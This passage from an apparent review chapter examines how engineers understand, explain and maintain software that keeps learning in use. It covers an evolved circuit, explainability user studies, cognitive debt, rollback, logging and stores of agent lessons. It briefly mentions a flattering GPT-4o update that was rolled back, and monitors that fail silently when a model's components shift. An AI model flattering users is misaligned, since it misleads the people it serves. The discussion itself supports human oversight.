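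They also see a difficulty with measurement. A system that changes its structure has to change its instruments, because a gauge that suited the old structure may measure nothing useful in the new one. Measuring everything doesn't solve this. In a wireless network, for example, messages reporting the devices' locations can use up the capacity needed for real traffic.

The chapter proposes a research programme but does not test it. Its weak point is that people would depend on the system's account of itself. If that account is wrong, people who no longer understand the system independently would struggle to notice. They would need a way to investigate the system from outside, and an experiment with a computer chip shows how much such an investigation can reveal.

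### Thompson's evolved circuit

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. The circuit had to output a steady five volts for one tone and zero for the other. He used a chip that software can rewire, and gave the algorithm a 10-by-10 block of cells in one corner.

The task would be easy with a clock to time the waves. As Thompson explains in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, he allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, and the waves it had to time were about 100,000 times longer. Many people thought it couldn't be done. The procedure was simple:

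1. A program generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each of which specified a complete configuration of the 100 cells.
2. It loaded each configuration onto the real chip and played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. The score was higher the more the circuit's average output voltage differed between the two tones.
3. It kept the best string and made 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering strings from the previous generation, with a preference for high scorers.
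4. It repeated the second and third steps for 5,000 generations.

This took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. The output looked right by generation 3,500, and the last occasional errors disappeared around generation 4,100.

Thompson watched the process on an oscilloscope and photographed the output at various stages. He wrote that some of the intermediate waveforms "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The chip's makers intended the cells to switch cleanly between on and off, but the algorithm was not restricted to this and used whatever the transistors did when connected in ways that an engineer would avoid.

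He then tried to find out which parts of the circuit mattered. He traced every path that led to the output and found that only about half the cells and wires lay on one. Next, a program held cells at constant values, one after another, and checked whether the circuit still worked. Where the effect was too small for the program to detect, Thompson watched the oscilloscope for minutes at a time. Performance got worse when he held certain cells constant, even though they had no path to the output, so they must have influenced their neighbours by some route other than the wires.

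Thompson had a complete and correct wiring diagram of the circuit, had chosen the procedure that produced the design, and could see that the circuit did its job. But the diagram was misleading about what the circuit depended on, and the photographs from successive generations showed when each improvement appeared but not how it worked. So neither a full list of a system's parts nor a full record of its development is enough to understand its structure.

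Engineers later explained part of how the circuit worked. They found that its feedback loops stop while the input voltage is high and start again when the voltage drops. The output then settles within about 200 nanoseconds. They couldn't explain how the circuit detected the length of a pulse when it appeared to be inactive during the pulse.

Partial knowledge like this is useful. An engineer could make such a circuit usable by adding a simple mechanism that detects a failure and resets the circuit, but to design that mechanism she would have to know something about how the circuit fails. The people who analysed Thompson's circuit could study it for as long as they liked because its design had stopped changing. Engineers working on a lifelong learner would have less time, since the shop's predictor stays the same for only ten minutes.

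### Whether explanations help

Software explanations are supposed to do this kind of analysis quickly enough to be useful, but they are still immature. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) reviewed 105 studies in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* and found that most proposals for self-explaining systems remain conceptual. They also found no accepted standard for judging an explanation, and many researchers preferred computer-calculated scores because trials with people are slow and expensive. Li and colleagues call the use of language models for this purpose preliminary. When such models explain code, they usually describe what it contains but not what it does when it runs.

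The most relevant trial with people concerns a web application much like the shop. It can add or remove servers and show users more or less optional content, and it learns online by trial and error. Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, tested a dashboard that displays the reasons for its choices. The system has a separate learner for each of three goals: satisfied users, revenue and low running costs. Each learner estimates the long-run value Q of taking action a in situation s, and the system takes the action with the highest total:

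Q(s, a) = Q_users(s, a) + Q_revenue(s, a) + Q_costs(s, a)

The dashboard shows the three parts that add up to the reward. In one example, the number of requests rose and the revenue learner still favoured adding a server, but the system cut the optional content instead. This kept users satisfied and costs low but reduced revenue. An engineer who disliked that choice could see which part of the reward to change.

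The researchers asked 54 software engineers, most of them at universities, eight multiple-choice questions about 21 time steps of the system's operation. The engineers answered 76 per cent correctly, compared with 21 per cent for random guessing, and a third got every question right. They found it hardest to work out why the system had made a decision and how certain it had been. The two hardest questions were answered correctly by 61 and 63 per cent. Only 22 engineers had correctly answered the preliminary questions about the instructions, which suggests that the dashboard takes some learning.

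Metzger and colleagues left out a control group because, they argued, engineers without the dashboard could only have guessed. The study therefore shows that people can read the dashboard, but not how much it adds to ordinary graphs and logs. For the 2024 journal version, the team split 73 engineers into one group with the dashboard and one without, and also asked the engineers how confident they were in their answers.

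Similar methods have had modest results in controlled comparisons. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues showed 124 non-experts a program playing a simple strategy game. One group saw which parts of the screen influenced the program's choices, another saw bars showing the rewards it predicted, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the program significantly better than the group that saw neither.

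Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, showed people explanations of agents playing the video game Ms. Pacman and asked what goal each agent was pursuing. With three of the four explanation methods, people did no better than chance. They were generally overconfident, and how well they felt they understood an explanation was unrelated to whether they were right. This matters for any plan that relies on operators to notice when they no longer understand a system, because they may feel that they understand it long after they have stopped doing so.

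None of these trials tested whether people could follow a system through months of change. Metzger and colleagues took their 21 time steps from a period after the initial learning had settled. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) also explained a program that had finished learning. The program moved bicycles among five simulated docking stations, and each explanation described a slightly different situation in which it would have chosen another action.

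Their measurements of speed suggest that some explanations would be out of date if the program kept learning. One method produced each explanation in under a millisecond, but first needed more than 13 hours of training on the program's past decisions. In that time, the shop's predictor would change about 80 times, so the explanations would describe a predictor that was no longer in use. About one in five of this method's explanations also described an impossible situation, such as a station holding more bicycles than it had room for. Three other methods needed no training and never described an impossible situation, but took between 35 and 191 seconds for each explanation. That would be quick enough to investigate a complaint about the shop, but hardly quick enough to explain each of thousands of decisions a day. The researchers scored all four methods by computer and did not test whether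 the explanations helped anyone.

### What programmers understand of AI-assisted code

Programmers who work with AI face a related problem, because they are increasingly responsible for code they did not write. In *Rethinking Software Development as a Self-Adaptive Socio-Technical System*, Cámara (2026) uses the term cognitive debt for the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding, which can build up even when the code is good. Suppose an agent changes an online service so that customers can delete their personal data while the company keeps the transaction records the law requires. The change passes every check, and accepting it without human involvement takes the least effort. If the team makes the same choice for the next hundred changes, nobody on the team may know how deletion works.

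Cámara proposes that a person sometimes walk through a change after it has passed the checks, purely to preserve people's understanding of the system. He built a small mathematical model of the decision and found conditions under which the walkthrough was worth doing. The probabilities and costs in the model are invented, so it shows that the trade-off is coherent but not how fast cognitive debt grows.

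A randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gives some idea of the size of the effect. Fifty-two programmers, most of them junior, worked on tasks with a Python library they had not used before, some with an AI assistant and others without. In a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average and the other group 67 per cent. The largest gap was on questions about debugging, the skill people need when AI-written code goes wrong. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who just handed over the work, although those who asked may have been more curious to begin with.

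A company's own records might look more reassuring if its developers used AI to propose twice as many code changes and the share later reverted did not rise. If people were losing control of the code, one might expect a larger share of the changes to fail.

But a reversal happens only when someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change, so the share of changes reversed leaves out faults that nobody has found or that a later change repaired. If the number of changes doubles and the share reversed stays the same, the number of reversals also about doubles. Most importantly, the share measures the quality of the code rather than what people know about it. The company's developers could have produced equally good code while understanding less of it, and that loss would show up only when they had to do something difficult without help.

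Studies of AI-written code are only indirect evidence about systems that change themselves. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers gave the AI a task and could read the result before anyone used it. When a system learns while in use, it may be that nobody sets the task or reads the result, so people could lose more of their understanding. But the loss could also be smaller, because code is written partly for people to read, and nobody would have read the predictor's weights anyway.

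### Whether an explanation outlives the version it describes

People could keep up with a learning system much more easily if what they found out about one version stayed true of later ones. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks compute their answers, have some evidence on whether it does.

Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed language models of up to 2.8 billion weights through training on 300 billion tokens. They identified the components that the models used for several simple tasks and checked whether these stayed the same. A model's general method for a task tended to persist, but the components that carried out each step sometimes changed, with one taking over from another.

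Prakash and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They studied how a language model tracks which object is in which box, then examined versions given further training, some of it in arithmetic. These versions tracked the objects better but used essentially the same mechanism.

These results give some support to advocates of lifelong learning. If a system's methods change more slowly than its weights, engineers don't have to relearn the system every time the weights change, and an accurate general account of how it works might last for months. But a monitor that watches one component could stop working without warning when another component takes over that component's job. Both studies covered a few narrow tasks, using training data that researchers had chosen. They therefore provide little evidence about a system that has spent years learning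 from whatever its users did, or one that can change its own structure.

### Compilers and other things nobody reads

If people do lose much of their comprehension, some engineers would reply that they have managed without full comprehension for decades. Nobody understands the whole of a modern operating system or a bank's software. Each engineer knows a part and trusts the rest because it has worked so far. Programmers also rely on compilers every day and almost never read the resulting machine code. On this view, reading a learned predictor's reasoning is just as unnecessary, and people should judge predictors and compilers by their results.

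Defenders of comprehension answer that this trust is justified for a compiler in ways that it can't be for a learning system. Everyone using a given version has the same compiler, and the same input will normally give the same output tomorrow. A written standard defines what programs in the language mean, so people can tell when the compiler is wrong. Most programmers don't understand how the compiler works, but some people do, and they can repair it.

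The written standard may be the most important of these differences. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random programs and ran them through several compilers. The standard required every compiler to give the same result, so if the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years, they found more than 325 previously unreported errors. Compilers are less reliable than most programmers assume, but people can find the mistakes without reading the compiled code, because they know what it should do.

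The comparison with compilers therefore works for some learning systems but not others. The shop can reasonably judge the server predictor by results alone, because it can measure within a second whether a page met the half-second limit. It has no such standard for the assistant. Judging whether a refund was generous, foolish or fraudulent takes some knowledge of why the assistant offered it.

Even where results are easy to measure, three situations seem to call for a person who understands the system. One is diagnosis. A monitor can show that pages are slow, but not whether the predictor has learned something false, a server has a fault, or customers have changed their habits. Restoring last week's version helps only with the first. An AI agent may be able to tell these apart, and the OpsHarness agent that Huang and colleagues tested became fairly good at finding the causes of failures.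 But it learned from engineers who recorded the true cause of each failure, so someone had to be able to identify it.

Accountability is another reason understanding matters. If the assistant refuses a refund in June that it would have granted in May, the customer is entitled to ask why. The company can accept liability and pay without understanding the system, but it can't give a truthful reason unless someone can reconstruct what the assistant learned in between. Paying may be enough for a shop. A hospital or a court also needs the reason, because it has to judge whether the same thing will happen to the next person.

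The strongest argument for keeping people who understand the system is that it may fail in a way nobody prepared for. Tests, monitors and fallbacks deal with dangers that someone thought of. When something else goes wrong, people have to reason from how the system works, which Naur's original team could do and their successors could not. Because such failures are rare, it is tempting to do without the people who could handle them. For the same reason, a good record over several years, such as an unchanged share of reverted code, is weak evidence of whether those people are still needed.

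Different situations call for different kinds of understanding. Customers and regulators mostly want to know what the system did in the past, operators need to predict what it will do, and anyone dealing with a new kind of failure needs to know how it is structured. A company that keeps complete logs may be able to answer every complaint and still be unable to handle an emergency. Some engineers would maintain the learning process instead of the software it produces, but they would then need to understand that process well enough to see why it had gone wrong.

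### Evidence that would decide it

Researchers could test directly whether comprehension helps. They would let one copy of a system learn for a year and keep another frozen. They would periodically quiz the engineers responsible for each copy, with separate questions about its structure, its behaviour in new situations and its history. They would then introduce faults, including some that the system's monitors were not built to detect, and record how long the engineers took to find the true cause, how much damage occurred in the meantime, and whether the repair lasted. Other teams would get the same faults with only logs and explanation tools, and one team would consist entirely of AI agents.

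If quiz scores fell faster for the learning copy but did not predict success in repairing it, critics would have little reason to worry about the loss. If the people who understood the system repaired unfamiliar faults much better than everyone else, including the AI agents, engineers would have to count lost comprehension, like bad updates, as a drawback of learning. The separate scores would show which kind of comprehension is worth preserving. In a related comparison, Cámara plans to measure how different ways of dividing work between people and AI agents affect developers' understanding and their ability to modify the software later.

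Companies can check whether their own staff are losing track of a system without waiting for such a trial. Every week, the shop could show its operators 20 new customer requests and ask them to predict the assistant's reply before seeing it. If they are usually right 90 per cent of the time, chance alone will move the weekly score by about seven percentage points either way, so one bad week means little. Over four weeks the margin shrinks to about three points, and a fall from 90 to 75 per cent would be hard to dismiss as chance. Because people judge their own understanding so unreliably, a falling score may be their first sign of a problem.

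## Who maintains software that keeps changing itself?

If operators can no longer predict how the shop's assistant will behave, they will also find it hard to repair. With ordinary software, they can usually send a difficult repair back to the developers, who wrote the code and can trace a fault to the decision that caused it. But when a system learns in use, the fault may come from something it learned months after the developers finished, at a branch they have never visited.

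### Shipping the history with the product

Gabor and colleagues expect responsibility for the system to pass at release from its developers to maintenance staff at the customer's site. Before release, the developers can trace anything odd back through the earlier steps of development. The maintenance staff did not build the system, so they need some way to find out what it does and why.

The proposed answer is "eternal deployment", in which developers ship an image of the process that produced the program rather than a single finished program. Later changes add to this image and hardly ever remove anything. Each new version can carry the complete previous version inside its internal state. If an engineer at one of the shop's branches wondered why the predictor rents so many servers on Thursdays, she could open successively older versions until she found where this behavior began.

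Gabor and colleagues stop short of recommending this because designing such systems still raises many unanswered questions. For now, they would keep only the scenarios, which record situations along with the system's behaviour and score in each, and apply ordinary "destructive updates" to everything else. They don't list the questions, but two are easy to see. The history may contain personal data that the law requires the shop to delete, and old versions may stop working when an outside supplier withdraws a component they depend on.

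Scenarios are easier to keep, but an engineer can explain less with them. If the assistant refused a refund in a scenario in March and granted it in the same scenario in June, she knows that something changed between those dates, but not what. She also learns nothing about situations that nobody recorded.

### One fault, from complaint to repair

Suppose the shop lets the assistant keep its notes instead of erasing them at midnight. In June, refunds at one branch triple because the assistant is offering money back to everyone who orders from a particular supplier. The branch's own engineer has to deal with the problem.

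She first has to work out what kind of fault it is, and Krentsel and colleagues offer a useful scheme for this. If the shop's written rules already forbid refunds without a complaint, the program is breaking a requirement, and she should correct it and add a test. If there is no such rule, someone with authority over refunds has to decide what it should be. Or the assistant may be relying on an assumption that is no longer true, perhaps because the supplier used to deliver late but changed carriers in April. More than one of these may apply.

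Next, she has to reproduce the fault away from customers, using the assistant's notes exactly as they were at the time. If there were 400, she can remove half, check whether the assistant still makes the offer, and keep halving whichever group causes it. If a single note is responsible, she will find it within nine rounds, but two notes may cause the offer only in combination.

Chance complicates the search. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) compared identical runs of a language-model agent, using settings they had expected to make the runs comparable. About 32 of 168 tasks succeeded in one run and failed in another, although the total score barely changed. The engineer should therefore repeat each round several times before trusting the result.

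None of this is possible unless the shop has kept the right records:

| What to log | What the engineer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Data: the conversation, the customer's rating and every note in force | Replay the offer and find the experience behind it |
| Version: the model, program, instructions and tools in use | Rebuild the assistant that made the offer |
| Trigger: the event that led to each change | See why the assistant changed when it did |
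| Approval: the person or automatic check that accepted the change | Find other changes that passed the same faulty check |

If she finds the note and deletes it, the offers return a week later, because customers still rate refunds highly and the assistant learns the same thing from new conversations. A lasting repair has to change something the assistant cannot rewrite. She could subtract the cost of each refund from the score it learns from, and add the June conversations to the tests that every later version must pass.

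If she can't find the cause quickly, she may want to restore the assistant as it was on 1 March. OpenAI rolled back its flattering GPT-4o update, but that fault was only days old. By June, restoring the March version would lose three months of useful notes and any information about new suppliers. The March version may also mishandle data that later versions stored. If the assistant began storing promises such as "refund if not there by Friday" in a new field in April, the March version would ignore that field and break the promises. Tan considers a fallback safe only if the switch is reversible and doesn't corrupt data that versions share.

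People will have adjusted too. Regular customers now expect refunds, and some order from that supplier because of the refunds. The branch may have moved the staff who used to handle complaints to other work. Krentsel and colleagues point out that releasing a program can change how its users behave, so the tests from March may not show how well the March version would work with today's customers.

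### Entanglement and hidden feedback loops

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the future work that a convenient solution creates. In the mid-2010s, D. Sculley and other Google engineers described two forms of it in machine learning, both of which make repairs like this one harder.

Entanglement means that nobody can change one part of a learned model in isolation, which the Google engineers summarized by saying that changing anything changes everything. Suppose the shop's developers remove unreliable weather data from the predictor. When it retrains, it will rely more on the day of the week and the date of payday, so its forecasts will change even on days when the weather data were right.

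In a hidden feedback loop, systems influence each other through the outside world, without any connection in the code. The assistant's refunds might attract bargain hunters who shop late at night. The predictor learns to rent more servers for those hours, so pages load quickly, and more bargain hunters come and ask for refunds. When the engineer stops the refunds, these customers leave and the predictor's night-time forecasts become wrong, although she did not change the predictor.

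Learned components also need more upkeep than the code they replace. Tan describes how a 50-line rule turns into training machinery, stored data, drift monitors and retraining triggers, each of which can fail. An engineer can read a faulty rule and correct it, but she has no comparable way to read how a neural network reached its decision.

### Turning run-time changes into reviewed code

Conflicts between human repairs and automatic changes already occur in systems that don't learn. Many companies describe their servers in text files that a tool can use to rebuild them. Operators and automatic tools then change the running servers directly, for instance by adding memory during a busy week, and nobody updates the files. The extra memory disappears the next time someone rebuilds the servers.

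Jiménez's doctoral thesis at the University of Victoria, *An Infrastructure for Autonomic and Continuous Long-Term Software Evolution* (2022), describes a tool that carries such changes back to the developers. It regularly collects the state of the servers from the cloud provider, compares this with the files and writes the differences as a code update. The update can go straight into the shared code or wait for a developer to review it. Adding it directly keeps the files current but also lets in the tool's mistakes. A reviewer can catch those mistakes, but until the review is done the files don't match the servers, and other people may edit the same lines.

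When the tool's edit conflicts with someone else's, Jiménez suggests giving the tool either higher or lower priority than everyone else. With high priority, it overwrites the other change, possibly erasing an engineer's repair. With low priority, it drops its own edit and must also undo the corresponding change on the running servers. Companies that adopt such a tool should choose this setting deliberately.

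Jiménez tested a prototype on a small service that converts media files. When an operator moved a virtual machine's storage through the provider's control panel, the tool detected the move and corrected the record, and a final check found no remaining differences. One step in the initial set-up still had to be done by hand. The demonstration shows that the mechanism works, but not how much maintenance it would save over several years.

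The method suits changes that people can read, such as a line that doubles a server's memory, and it could also work for the assistant's notes. Nobody can judge a proposal to alter 50,000 of the predictor's weights by reading it, so the review of weights depends entirely on the quality of the tests.

### Software that contains its own engineering process

Tan proposes measuring a system's autonomy by its revision authority, the highest level of its own design that an AI may change without human involvement. A self-tuning system adjusts its settings. A self-rewriting system replaces its own code but keeps the same connections to other software, and a self-architecting system redesigns its components and their connections. By this measure, the shop's predictor has the lowest grade of autonomy, self-tuning, even though it changes itself 144 times a day. If a different kind of model would suit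 the shop better, the predictor can neither detect this nor do anything about it.

The grades matter for maintenance because Tan attaches a record to each, which people must be able to audit:

- For self-tuning, the record is a log of what changed in the workload, the old and new settings, and the result.
- For self-rewriting, it consists of the changes to the code, the test results, the evidence that a rewrite was necessary, and a fallback that does not use AI.
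- For self-architecting, the AI also has to supply new tests, since the old ones no longer fit, and an argument that they still protect the original requirements.

Auditors have to be able to follow that argument, so a redesign can't be more complicated than people can understand. Tan considers self-architecting an aspiration, and supports the whole scheme with reasoning and a comparison to self-driving cars, but no trial. The middle grade looks the most promising for maintainers because ordinary code is easier to inspect and repair than a network, though they will benefit only if someone has time to read what the AI writes.

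Frattini, Feldt and Lenberg (2026), in *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact*, imagine a product that contains its own engineering process. Companies would write down how they gather requirements, design, program and test as instructions that AI agents can carry out. The agents and instructions would form an engine that builds and updates software on request, and eventually each product might include its own engine. If such an engine had built the shop's assistant, engineers would find and correct the instruction that led to the excessive refunds, then have the engine rebuild the assistant, rather than edit the assistant directly. If one engine served a thousand shops, a bad instruction could cause the same fault in all of them, but a good repair could also reach all of them.

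The researchers deliberately took this scenario to an extreme and discussed it with four senior practitioners. Three rated its plausibility five out of five, and one of them said that building new products this way was already the convention at their company. The fourth, who leads AI engineering in the automotive sector, rated it two. This person expects software engineering to become automatic in some way but thinks, much as Naur did, that engineers know things they cannot put into words. The same person gave the scenario full marks for desirability.

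Four interviews can show that practitioners take an idea seriously, but they can't show that it will work. Three of the four interviewees have jobs devoted to AI, and the interviewer who presented the scenario also collected the ratings. Frattini and colleagues acknowledge these limits and plan to build an engine for a restricted class of systems, partly to find out which skills engineers can write down.

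In their scenario, people oversee the engines and handle the cases the engines pass to them. Cámara proposes a feedback loop that determines when to involve people. If an agent keeps failing, for example, the loop might call a specialist or reduce the agent's authority. This proposal, too, is based on a model with invented numbers.

### A growing store of lessons

Agents that learn by writing notes leave their maintainers a growing collection of advice. Zhang and colleagues warn that large stores of skills and memories build up "operational debt". Krentsel and colleagues see a precedent in expert systems, earlier AI programs that stored specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. Even though experts wrote the rules, the rule collections became inconsistent and expensive to maintain, and agents can write lessons much faster than people can check them.

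Krentsel and colleagues would give every lesson an owner, a scope, its supporting evidence, conditions for reviewing it and a test of whether it still helps. Their example is a lesson to double a time limit because a web service is slow. Once someone has fixed the service, the lesson should be removed, and it should never spread to a system that has to respond quickly.

IBM has some experience with this kind of maintenance. Jayaram and colleagues built software, now part of the company's products, that draws one to three short lessons from each task an agent attempts. The software then merges near-duplicate lessons into guidelines and counts how many lessons support each one. For agents built on DeepSeek-V3.2, it reduced 290 lessons to 191 guidelines.

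One well-supported guideline for reading long lists that arrive a page at a time was to keep requesting pages until one contained fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service sent five items per page, so the agent stopped after the first page and failed a task that it had passed without the guideline. The researchers reworded the guideline by hand so that the agent would continue until a page was empty. The agent then passed the task, and its success rate on hard tasks rose from 66.7 to 73.0 per cent.

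Many separate attempts had produced the faulty advice, so a large number of supporting lessons does not guarantee that advice is right. Jayaram and colleagues say they would not let such a memory run unattended without some signal that a lesson is correct or up to date. They also found that an early version of the merging step had silently discarded the support counts and other information about where guidelines came from. The shop's engineer would have the same trouble tracing the refund note if it were merged from 12 older notes with no link to the original conversations.

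Keeping the store small does not solve the maintenance problem, because the agent then benefits less from it. When the IBM team condensed all 191 guidelines into 12 rules, the agent's success rate rose by 2.9 percentage points, compared with 9.5 for the full set. Each of 144 guidelines was based on a single lesson, and much of the benefit came from these. A maintainer who deletes rare advice to save work may therefore delete the most useful guidelines.

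Other researchers want to filter lessons automatically. The method in *Let Them Sleep* (2026) gives every lesson a half-life, so that old ones must be validated again. It also condenses records of failures into a rule and then deletes the records. This limits the memory's size but destroys the evidence an engineer would need if the rule turned out to be wrong. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) finds that lessons that help in one case can do harm in others, and that testing them before storage can expose the unsafe ones. Narrowing the scope of unsafe lessons repairs some of them. The shop's refund note might have been harmless if it had applied only to parcels that were actually late.

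### Less maintenance, or different maintenance

Supporters of lifelong learning hope that it will spare people much of this work. In *Closing the Dependability Gap*, an early position paper, Göschka and Froihofer complain that constant human maintenance is expensive, introduces errors and may be too slow for the system it serves. They propose re-engineering software while it runs. Sceptics answer that people would still have to label data, revise goals, update tests and read logs, and that these tasks may need scarcer skills than the programming they replace.

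Companies that use self-adaptation have mostly kept people involved. In *Self-Adaptation in Industry*, 100 practitioners described how automatic most of their organisation's self-adaptive systems were. Nineteen said they were fully automatic, 31 said semi-automatic and 47 said a mixture. One wrote "fully-automated till first incident". Twelve described changes that depended on a person receiving an alert or approving the tool's suggestion.

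Surveyed practitioners cited savings in money or computing resources as a benefit 38 times, and support for engineers, including a lighter workload, 18 times. But *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (2022) reports that 35 per cent of those surveyed regularly had difficulties with self-adaptation and another 40 per cent sometimes did. These answers are impressions, and nobody compared the savings with the difficulties in hours or money. *Preliminary Results of a Survey on the Use of Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022) reports that the researchers recruited participants from their own contacts, who may favour the technology.

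The survey also provides little information about systems that learn. The most common kind of adaptation was automatic scaling, such as adding servers, and learning came up only 12 times among the ways of analysing a system's condition. The invitations went out between November 2020 and July 2022, before AI agents that write and revise code came into wide use.

Whether learning saves work probably depends on how many different versions a company would otherwise have to maintain. In an invented example, each release of a frozen assistant takes 60 hours and a shop makes four a year, for a total of 240 hours. A learning assistant takes 150 hours a year for its goals, tests and logs, plus 40 hours for each fault it learns. At a single shop, learning therefore saves work only if the assistant learns no more than two faults a year.

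Suppose the company has 60 branches and the 150 hours cover all of them. If every branch needs its own version, frozen releases take 14,400 hours, and learning still saves work with up to 356 learned faults a year, or almost six per branch. But if one frozen version suits every branch, releases take only 240 hours, and learning takes more work than that once there are three learned faults a year across the whole chain.

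To settle the dispute, companies would have to publish real figures of this kind for similar frozen and learning systems. The figures should cover several years, because technical debt appears later than the cost of building the learning machinery. They should list hours spent on data, goals, tests, logs and repairs separately, and include work by on-site staff and customer service as well as developers. Otherwise, a company could report a saving when it had only moved the work to another department.

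The figures should also include the cost of keeping people ready for faults that automation can't handle. Krentsel and colleagues warn that operators who see only rare, difficult cases lose the routine practice they need to deal with them. Companies could also count how many repairs don't last a year. If an engineer has to delete the same refund note every month, a simple count of closed faults would record each deletion as a success.
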